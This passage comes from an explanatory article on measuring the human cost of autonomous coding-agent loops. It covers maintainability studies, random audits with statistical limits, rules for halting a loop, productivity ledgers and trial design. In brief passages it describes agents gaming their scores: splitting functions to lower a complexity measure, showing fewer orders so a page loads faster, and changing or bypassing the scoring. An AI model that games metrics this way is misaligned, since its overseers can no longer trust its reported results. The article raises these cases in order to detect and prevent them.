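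It is less clear how much this hinders later work. In *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) gave agents the same task on top of working code written by either people or agents. The agents usually did worse on agent-written code, by up to 13.1 percentage points. Standard complexity measures mostly didn't explain the difference. The clearest signals were differences in how the code checked its input and handled errors. Ronacher expects trouble in these areas, but the study doesn't show that extra defences were the cause.

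By contrast, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, found that agents did no worse building on their own earlier changes than on the developers' when the inherited code passed all earlier tests and the next task wasn't already done. Overall, agents completed 5.6 percentage points fewer tasks when they built on their own changes, but two-thirds of those starting points already failed earlier tests.

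This suggests that broken behaviour matters more than untidy code, at least at first. Each sequence contained only three tasks, most of them small, so the study can't show what happens after a hundred rounds. Both studies tested whether agents could build on the code, while Ronacher is mainly worried about people. *Everything but the Software* (2026) cites a partly randomised study by Borg and colleagues that found no significant difference in maintainability with AI assistants from late 2024, but those tools were far less autonomous than today's loops. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) found that several quality measures varied more between agents than between agents and people.

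### Slowing the decay

The findings of Pan and colleagues support having the loop reject any change that breaks an earlier test. The harness can also flag code that gets too complex. In *Metrics-in-the-Loop*, Chapados, Gagné and Dziri (2026) gave agents a list of overly complex functions each time the agents changed the code. On *SlopCodeBench*, this cut the erosion of GPT-6 Luna's code from 0.70 to almost zero. They found no clear effect on correctness, though they couldn't rule out a small loss when they also reported untested lines to the agents.

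However, complexity works better as a warning than as a score to optimise, because an agent can lower erosion by splitting a large function into pieces that together are just as hard to follow. When Chapados and colleagues merged helper functions that the code used only once back into their callers, only 8% to 18% of the improvement remained for three of the four models on that benchmark. The total number of branches in those models' code still fell by 14% to 21%, so the agents had simplified some of it.

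*Your Wish Is My Commit* (2026) found that most of the improvement came from an agent's first clean-up pass, while later passes added more code and more dependencies between parts of the code. A team could therefore run only one clean-up after a batch of changes.

A person is still the best judge of whether people can understand the code. Once a month, a developer could pick an important file and explain it to a colleague without asking an agent. If neither can say why a fallback exists, they should find out whether the case it handles can occur, and if it can't, have the agent remove the fallback. An hour a month for each important part of the system seems reasonable. Controlling decay therefore takes more time than controlling noise or gaming, but losing track of the system could take up far more.

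### When the score measures the wrong thing

Suppose the accountants switch to software that reads sales directly from the shop's database. The export loop can keep speeding up the export for months. Its log would look the same if the accountants still used the file every night, so analyzing the log can't reveal that nobody needs the work. A held-out check can't reveal this either, because it applies the same measure to different orders.

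A metric can also stop measuring what users need while they are still using the product. Support staff complain that the orders page takes six seconds to load, so a loop tries to reduce the loading time. The first changes remove slow database queries, which helps the staff. Once those gains run out, the loop makes the page load faster still by showing 10 orders instead of 25. The score improves again, but the staff now have to click through more pages.

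Faults that the loop misses show up outside it, such as when the score keeps rising but complaints continue or nobody uses the improved feature. Software Mansion relies on people to decide which work is safe to automate and how to verify it, and to improve the loop when it fails. An agent can collect complaints and usage figures, but a person has to decide what they mean for the goal.

Giving every goal an end date is a good precaution, because the loop then stops unless someone who uses the result confirms that the goal still matters. For a page or an app, a few users can try the old and new versions without knowing which is which. If they prefer the old version even though the score has improved a lot, the metric needs to change. These checks take perhaps half an hour per goal every month or two.

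### Auditing a random sample

None of these checks covers faults that nobody thought to look for. A team can estimate how common those faults are by reading a random sample of finished work in full.

1. Before sampling, write down what counts as a serious fault, such as a wrong payment, lost data or a security hole.
2. List every change that the loop has kept and the team has released since the last audit.
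3. Have a script draw the sample, so that neither the agents nor the reader can choose easy cases.
4. Have someone who knows the code read the request and the whole change, try the result and repeat any measurement it relies on. They should read the agent's summary last.
5. Record each serious fault and its cause.

If 5% of changes had serious faults, the chance that 60 random changes contained none would be 0.95^60, or 4.6%. A reviewer who reads 60 random changes and finds no serious faults can therefore conclude, with 95% confidence, that the fault rate is below about 5%. In general, the upper limit is about 3/n when n changes have no faults, so a limit of 1% requires about 300 changes. Each fault found raises the limit on the fault rate.

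| Serious faults found | Upper limit after 60 readings | After 300 readings |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 7.7% | 1.6% |
| 2 | 10.1% | 2.1% |

These limits assume that the reader notices every serious fault. If the reader catches only a share d of them, the limit after a clean audit becomes about 3/(n × d). A reader who catches half needs about 60 clean readings to support a 10% limit, 120 for 5%, and 600 for 1%.

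A colleague can estimate d by planting known faults in copies of some changes and counting how many the reader finds. A reader who finds 14 of 20 has an apparent catch rate of 70%, but with so few faults the true rate could be as low as about 50%, so the team should use the lower figure. Planted faults can also overstate a human reader's catch rate, as they can an AI reviewer's.

At fifteen minutes each, reading 60 changes takes 15 hours and reading 300 takes 75. One person could read three a day and finish 60 in four working weeks. The result applies to the loop as it worked during that period, so a new model or a major change to the harness requires a new audit.

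The team should also sample each risk tier separately, because a sample made up mostly of button-label changes provides little evidence about changes to stored data. Even a 5% limit allows up to 50 serious faults in 1,000 changes, so an audit of this size can justify leaving styling changes unread, but not payment changes.

### When to halt the loop

Some findings should halt the loop at once, whatever the sample size. One is a fault that can do lasting harm, such as one that deletes customer data or opens a security hole. Another is evidence that an agent changed or bypassed the scoring, because that makes the scores for all its other work unreliable too.

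For other serious faults, the limit depends on the rate the team can accept. Suppose the team accepts faults in 1% of changes and reads 60 changes per audit. At that rate, at least one fault would appear in 45% of audits, so a single fault is weak evidence that the rate is too high. Two or more faults would appear in 12% of audits at a 1% rate and in 81% at a 5% rate.

Stopping the loop at the second fault is therefore a sensible rule if the reader misses few faults. After the first fault, the team should still search the unsampled work for similar ones. Before restarting the loop, the team should fix the cause and add a test for it. The next audit should sample only work done after the fix.

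## Measuring whether the burden has fallen

Random audits, calibrated evaluators and held-out tests all take human time, so a team that reads less code may have saved less time than its review records indicate. Some of the work may have shifted to the person who repairs a fault later, or to a colleague who has to work out what the unread code does. The team may also have stopped doing some of the work, such as considering whether a change fits the design.

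### Six measures and how people can game them

| Measure | What to count | How it can improve without any real gain |
|---|---|---|
| Human minutes per accepted change | All time spent setting tasks, watching, correcting and reading, divided by accepted changes | People skim, or split one change into three |
| Share read substantively | Changes with at least one written comment from a human reviewer | Reviewers add comments such as "nice" |
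| Rework | Changes that the team reverts or largely rewrites within 90 days | The team leaves bad code alone, or calls the rewrite a new feature |
| Escaped faults | Serious faults found after release, by users or by a random audit | Nobody looks, or people label serious faults as minor |
| Time to repair | Hours from the report of a fault to a working fix | Someone hides the symptom and closes the report |
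| Value delivered | Requests that the people who made them confirm as solved | The team picks easy requests |

Gaming one measure can often be detected in another. Skimming lowers the minutes per change but tends to let more faults escape, and splitting changes doesn't increase the number of solved requests. A team should read the six measures together and avoid setting a target for any one of them.

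The time people spend is the hardest thing to record. METR (2026) estimated how long seven of its staff spent working with Claude Code by counting each 10-minute window in which a person typed at least one message. A window counted once even if the person was directing three agents. A team can make the same estimate from its agent logs, but they won't show 25 minutes spent reading without typing. Reading and repair need a separate log, perhaps for one week in every month.

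The count also has to include the time of people who didn't run the agent. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026) describes a survey question about how many hours a respondent's own tool saved or added. The answers left out time spent on colleagues' AI-generated material, which team leads handled more often than others did.

### Why merged PRs and review time mislead

In June 2026, a US export control directive cut off access to Claude Fable 5 for 19 days. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) used the cutoff to compare 297 Fable 5 users with 8,908 developers who had used Opus 4.8 but never Fable 5. Having Fable 5 raised the share of PRs merged within a week by an estimated 1.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval −1.4 to +4.3).

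The stronger model may have helped in ways that this measure could not detect. Before its release, the developers who later used it already merged 92.7% of their PRs within a week, which left little room for improvement. In a sample of 2,019 PRs, authors merged 95% themselves and 90% had no approval from anyone else, so for such developers a merge mostly means that the author decided to keep the change.

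Counting merged PRs avoids that ceiling but has other problems. Across six model upgrades, developers who switched merged 2.4% more PRs a week than those who didn't, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The count would also miss the gain if a developer used the better model to finish the same number of harder tasks.

Review time has the opposite weakness, because it falls both when changes become easier to read and when people stop reading them. At the company that doubled its PRs, the slowest merges sped up again partly because fewer PRs got a careful review.

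### A ledger for a team of five

Suppose the online shop's five-person team stops reading most low-risk changes. It accepts 400 changes and solves 50 requests in both the month before the new policy and the month after, and it follows each month's changes for 90 days. All the figures are invented.

| | Month before | Month after |
|---|---|---|
| Setting tasks | 60 hours | 60 hours |
| Watching and approving | 40 hours | 40 hours |
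| Correcting agents | 40 hours | 60 hours |
| Reading changes, including audits | 200 hours | 100 hours |
| Human minutes per accepted change | 51 | 39 |
| Repairing faults in that month's changes | 20 hours | 60 hours |
| Total | 360 hours | 320 hours |
| Minutes per accepted change, with repairs | 54 | 48 |
| Share read substantively | 40% | 30% |
| Changes reverted or largely rewritten | 8 | 20 |
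| Serious escaped faults | 2 | 4 |
| Median time to repair | 3 hours | 5 hours |
| Requests solved | 50 | 50 |

The net saving is 40 hours, or 11%, which gives each person about one extra day a month. The review records show a saving of 100 hours, but people spent 20 more hours correcting agents, some of which had built on faulty code that nobody had read, and 40 more hours on repairs.

If the team counts only changes that lasted, the time per change falls from 55.1 minutes (360 hours for 392 changes) to 50.5 (320 hours for 380), a saving of 8%. One more fault that took 40 hours to repair would cancel the saving. The ledger also leaves out the harm the faults did to customers.

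Repair hours count toward the month in which the team merged the faulty change, even if the repairs happen later. If the team had spent only 25 of the 60 repair hours by the end of the second month, a manager who calculated the saving then would have reported 75 hours.

The team should also split the ledger by person. Suppose two people know the payment code. In the first month they spent 90 hours reading and 10 on repairs, and in the second they spent 60 hours reading and 50 on repairs. Their burden rose from 100 hours to 110, even though the team's total fell.

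### What developers believe about their own speed

People can be very wrong about whether agents save them time, so asking them is easier than measuring but less reliable. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial by METR that showed this. The 16 developers in the trial had worked on their projects for an average of five years. They listed 246 real tasks, and the researchers randomly decided whether AI was allowed for each one.

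| Estimate | Effect of AI on completion time |
|---|---|
| Developers' forecast beforehand | 24% shorter |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | 20% shorter |
| Forecast by economists | 39% shorter |
| Forecast by machine learning experts | 38% shorter |
| Measured result | 19% longer |

The 19% slowdown is now out of date, because the developers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. They were also working in large projects that they already knew well, and the confidence interval ran from 2% to 39% longer. The more lasting finding is that, even after finishing the work, the developers thought AI had saved them time when it had slowed them down.

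Developers in the trial also logged their own time on each task, so the trial doesn't show that all self-reports are useless. The developers were fairly good at forecasting which tasks would take longer, but they misjudged how their work compared with how it would have gone without AI. A team can therefore ask people to log their time, but it shouldn't ask them how much time an agent saved.

Later answers are more optimistic. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers in spring 2026, and their median estimate was that AI made them three times as fast. Their median estimates of the gain in the value of their work were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the question. Seven people gave at least two value estimates of ten times or more. METR could see public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

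### Why the trial was hard to repeat

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. With AI, the returning developers took 18% less time, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include no effect, and METR (2026) considers the data an unreliable guide to the real effect.

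The main problem was that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One described avoiding tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it. The trial therefore missed many of the tasks on which AI probably helped most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have deterred some developers.

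The remaining tasks had other problems. One developer finished none of the tasks assigned to the group without AI. Some developers found it hard to say how long a task had taken because they had worked on something else while the agent ran.

METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger than the trial showed. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) tried to correct for the missing tasks and developers and got a speed-up of 20%, compared with 6% overall in the trial. But the author deliberately chose assumptions that favoured a high figure, so the 20% shows how much the missing data could matter rather than how large the speed-up was.

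METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot of a newer design that doesn't require anyone to work without AI. Participants were randomly assigned either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and had eight hours of active human time to make the same program run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

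This doesn't contradict Hua's result, because the pilot measured human time on one task with a clear score, while Hua measured whether people merged their everyday work. The pilot comes closer to measuring the burden on people, but it can't show how much time either model saves compared with no AI, or how much repair the results would need later.

### Saving time on work that matters less

Even an accurate figure for time saved can overstate the benefit, because people change what they work on. METR (2026) gives the example of an engineer who spends four hours a day writing four documents and four hours on four PRs. AI then halves the time each PR takes, so the engineer still writes four documents but now writes eight PRs.

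With AI, the work the engineer used to do in a day would take six hours instead of eight, a gain of 33%. The work the engineer now does in a day would have taken 12 hours without AI, which looks like a gain of 50%. If the engineer divides the time sensibly between documents and PRs, the gain in value is between the two. For instance, if value is the square root of the product of documents and PRs, it rises from 4 to about 5.7, or 41%.

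The range widens as agents get faster. In METR's second example, AI cuts the time for a PR from five hours to one, and the three gains are 67% for the old work, 124% in value and 200% for the new work. Asking how long today's work would have taken by hand gives the 200% figure, the highest of the three.

Much of the new work may be of little use. In METR's study of its own staff, one person judged that about 3.5 of 8 PRs would not have existed without AI. METR uses the term "Cadillac task" for low-value work that someone does only because AI has made it easy. A dashboard that nobody needs can score well on human minutes, rework and faults, so the ledger also counts solved requests.

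### Who does the later maintenance

Even before coding agents, there were signs that AI could shift work to experienced people. *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers* (Xu, Medappa and colleagues, 2025) studied Microsoft's open-source projects after GitHub released a preview of Copilot in 2021. It compared programming languages that Copilot officially supported with those it didn't.

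The least active contributors made 43.5% more commits, while core developers made 19% fewer and reviewed 6.5% more code. PRs also needed 2.4% more revisions. That version of Copilot only completed code as people typed, so the size of the shift is weak evidence about current agents. But a team average would have hidden the shift, which is a good reason to split a ledger by person.

Many people also fear that agent-written code needs changing soon after it is merged. The analytics company GitClear examined about 153 million lines changed from 2020 to 2023 and reported that churn, the share of lines that developers revert or update within two weeks, rose as AI assistants spread. Other changes in how people worked over the same period could also explain the rise.

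*Will It Survive?* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) compared agent and human code more closely by following lines from 2,794 PRs within the same 215 projects. At any given time after the merge, developers were 17% less likely to modify an agent's line than a human's. This result gives every PR equal weight, and the difference is no longer significant when every line is weighted equally instead.

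The choice of weights can change the result greatly. Rahman and colleagues imagine 100 PRs, one with 10,000 lines that someone soon reformats and 99 with ten lines each that nobody touches. The share of code that has changed is 91% when weighted by line and 1% when weighted by PR.

A follow-up, *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026), analysed the same code in 88 ways. For agents that a person supervises, mostly Copilot, the choice of method changed the size of the difference from human code but not its direction. For the autonomous agent Devin, the conclusion depended on the method. When the analysis treated every line as independent, 15 of 22 comparisons across projects showed that people changed Devin's code sooner than human code. Only 3 did when the analysis allowed for lines in the same project changing together.

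*Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (Xia and Miller, 2026) found that agent-written lines were removed at about the same rate as human-written ones but were 49% more likely to be removed in a correction. When Rahman and colleagues repeated the analysis on their own data, the difference in corrections depended on how they classified the reason for each change. Under every method they tried, people rather than agents made most of the later changes to agent-written code.

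Churn by itself is a poor measure of burden. It counts planned improvements as well as repairs, and it can be low either because the code is good or because nobody dares to change it.

### Whether the next change gets harder

*Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) tested maintainability directly in an experiment with 151 participants, nearly all professional developers. The first group added a feature to a Java web application, some with AI assistance and some without. The researchers then randomly assigned these solutions to new participants to extend without AI.

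The new participants took a median of 136 minutes to extend the AI-assisted code and 173 minutes to extend the rest. Chance alone would produce a difference at least this large more than half the time (p = 0.56), so the study found neither a penalty nor a benefit. A moderate effect in either direction is still possible, since the interval for the difference ran from 90 minutes faster to 38 minutes slower for the AI-assisted code. The experiment also predates the wide use of coding agents and involved a single extension rather than years of them.

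*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (2025) found that code became more complex in open-source projects that adopted the coding tool Cursor. A doubling of complexity was associated with a 64.5% drop in the lines developers later added. By this estimate, a roughly threefold increase in complexity would cancel the speed gained from Cursor. But adding fewer lines isn't always a loss, and the estimate depends on a statistical model rather than an experiment.

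Neither study measured whether the team still understands its software. *Cognitive Tours* (Storey, 2026) distinguishes two ways of losing that understanding. Cognitive debt means that nobody on the team can confidently explain how the system works or predict what a change will affect. For example, nobody may know how a retried refund works. Intent debt means that the goals, limits and reasons behind the system aren't written down. The team may know how a retried refund works, for instance, but have no record of why refunds stop after 60 days. *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (2026) warns that missing reasons can be impossible to recover, and that agents without them may pursue the wrong goal.

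So far, researchers have defined these ideas but hardly measured them. Storey's own remedy, a tool for building guided tours through user needs, design decisions, code and tests, is still a prototype. It deliberately leaves the selecting and explaining to people so that they learn by doing it, and the time they spend would also count as part of the burden.

A team can turn Storey's definitions into a rough test. Every three months, two people could predict which parts of the system ten planned changes will affect, without asking an agent, then compare their predictions with what happened. They could also pick ten business rules from the code and look for a written reason for each. Falling scores would be a warning even if the rest of the ledger looked good. Repair time in the ledger rose from three hours to five, which may be an early sign of the same loss.

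### A fair trial

The ledger compares one month with the next, so the saving could be due to a new model, a holiday, a run of easy tasks or ordinary variation. If the human time per change has a standard deviation of 60 minutes, the measured saving of six minutes has a 95% interval from about −2 to +14 minutes.

A standard rule gives the number of changes a trial needs under each policy for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference:

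changes per policy = 16 × (standard deviation / difference)²

Here that is 16 × (60/6)², or 1,600, which is four months of this team's work under each policy. The rule assumes that changes are independent. Changes to the same code often aren't, as the Devin comparison showed, so the team may need more.

A company with eight teams could run the trial like this:

1. Fix the measures. Before starting, write down the six definitions, the follow-up period, the main comparison and the result that would justify keeping the policy. With 88 reasonable analyses to choose from, someone can usually find one that favours the answer they want. Common definitions would also help others use the results. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (2026), a review of productivity studies, found that even closely related findings usually agree or disagree only on direction, because researchers measure them so differently.
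2. Make the tasks comparable. Record each task's type, risk and expected duration before work begins. The METR developers' forecasts suggest that such estimates are good enough to balance the groups.
3. Stagger the introduction. All eight teams keep the old policy for two months. Two teams, drawn by lot, then switch each month until all have switched. This allows the kind of comparison that He and colleagues made between developers, except that chance decides who switches when.
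4. Check the groups before the switch. Make sure the first two teams weren't already improving faster than the others. Hua made a similar check by comparing the weeks before Fable 5's release with the weeks of its suspension.
5. Count everything that was due to happen. Tasks that people avoid or abandon stay in the results, and so do changes that a reviewer reads although the policy didn't require it.
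6. Wait for late faults. Follow every change for the same period, at least 90 days.

A two-week follow-up would miss most of the later work on merged code. In *Will It Survive?*, half of the modified lines changed more than about 40 days after the merge. Most of those changes weren't repairs, but faults can take weeks to appear, especially in code that runs only at the end of a month or a quarter.

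A single team of five can't stagger the new policy's introduction across teams, but it can have a script choose at random which low-risk changes someone reads, then compare faults and repair time between the read and unread changes. People are less likely to object than in METR's trial, since everyone keeps their agents. The comparison would miss some effects, though, because a fault in an unread change can slow work on a change that somebody did read. To see whether understanding is declining, the team could use the new policy in only one part of the system for six months and compare its prediction scores there with those for the rest.
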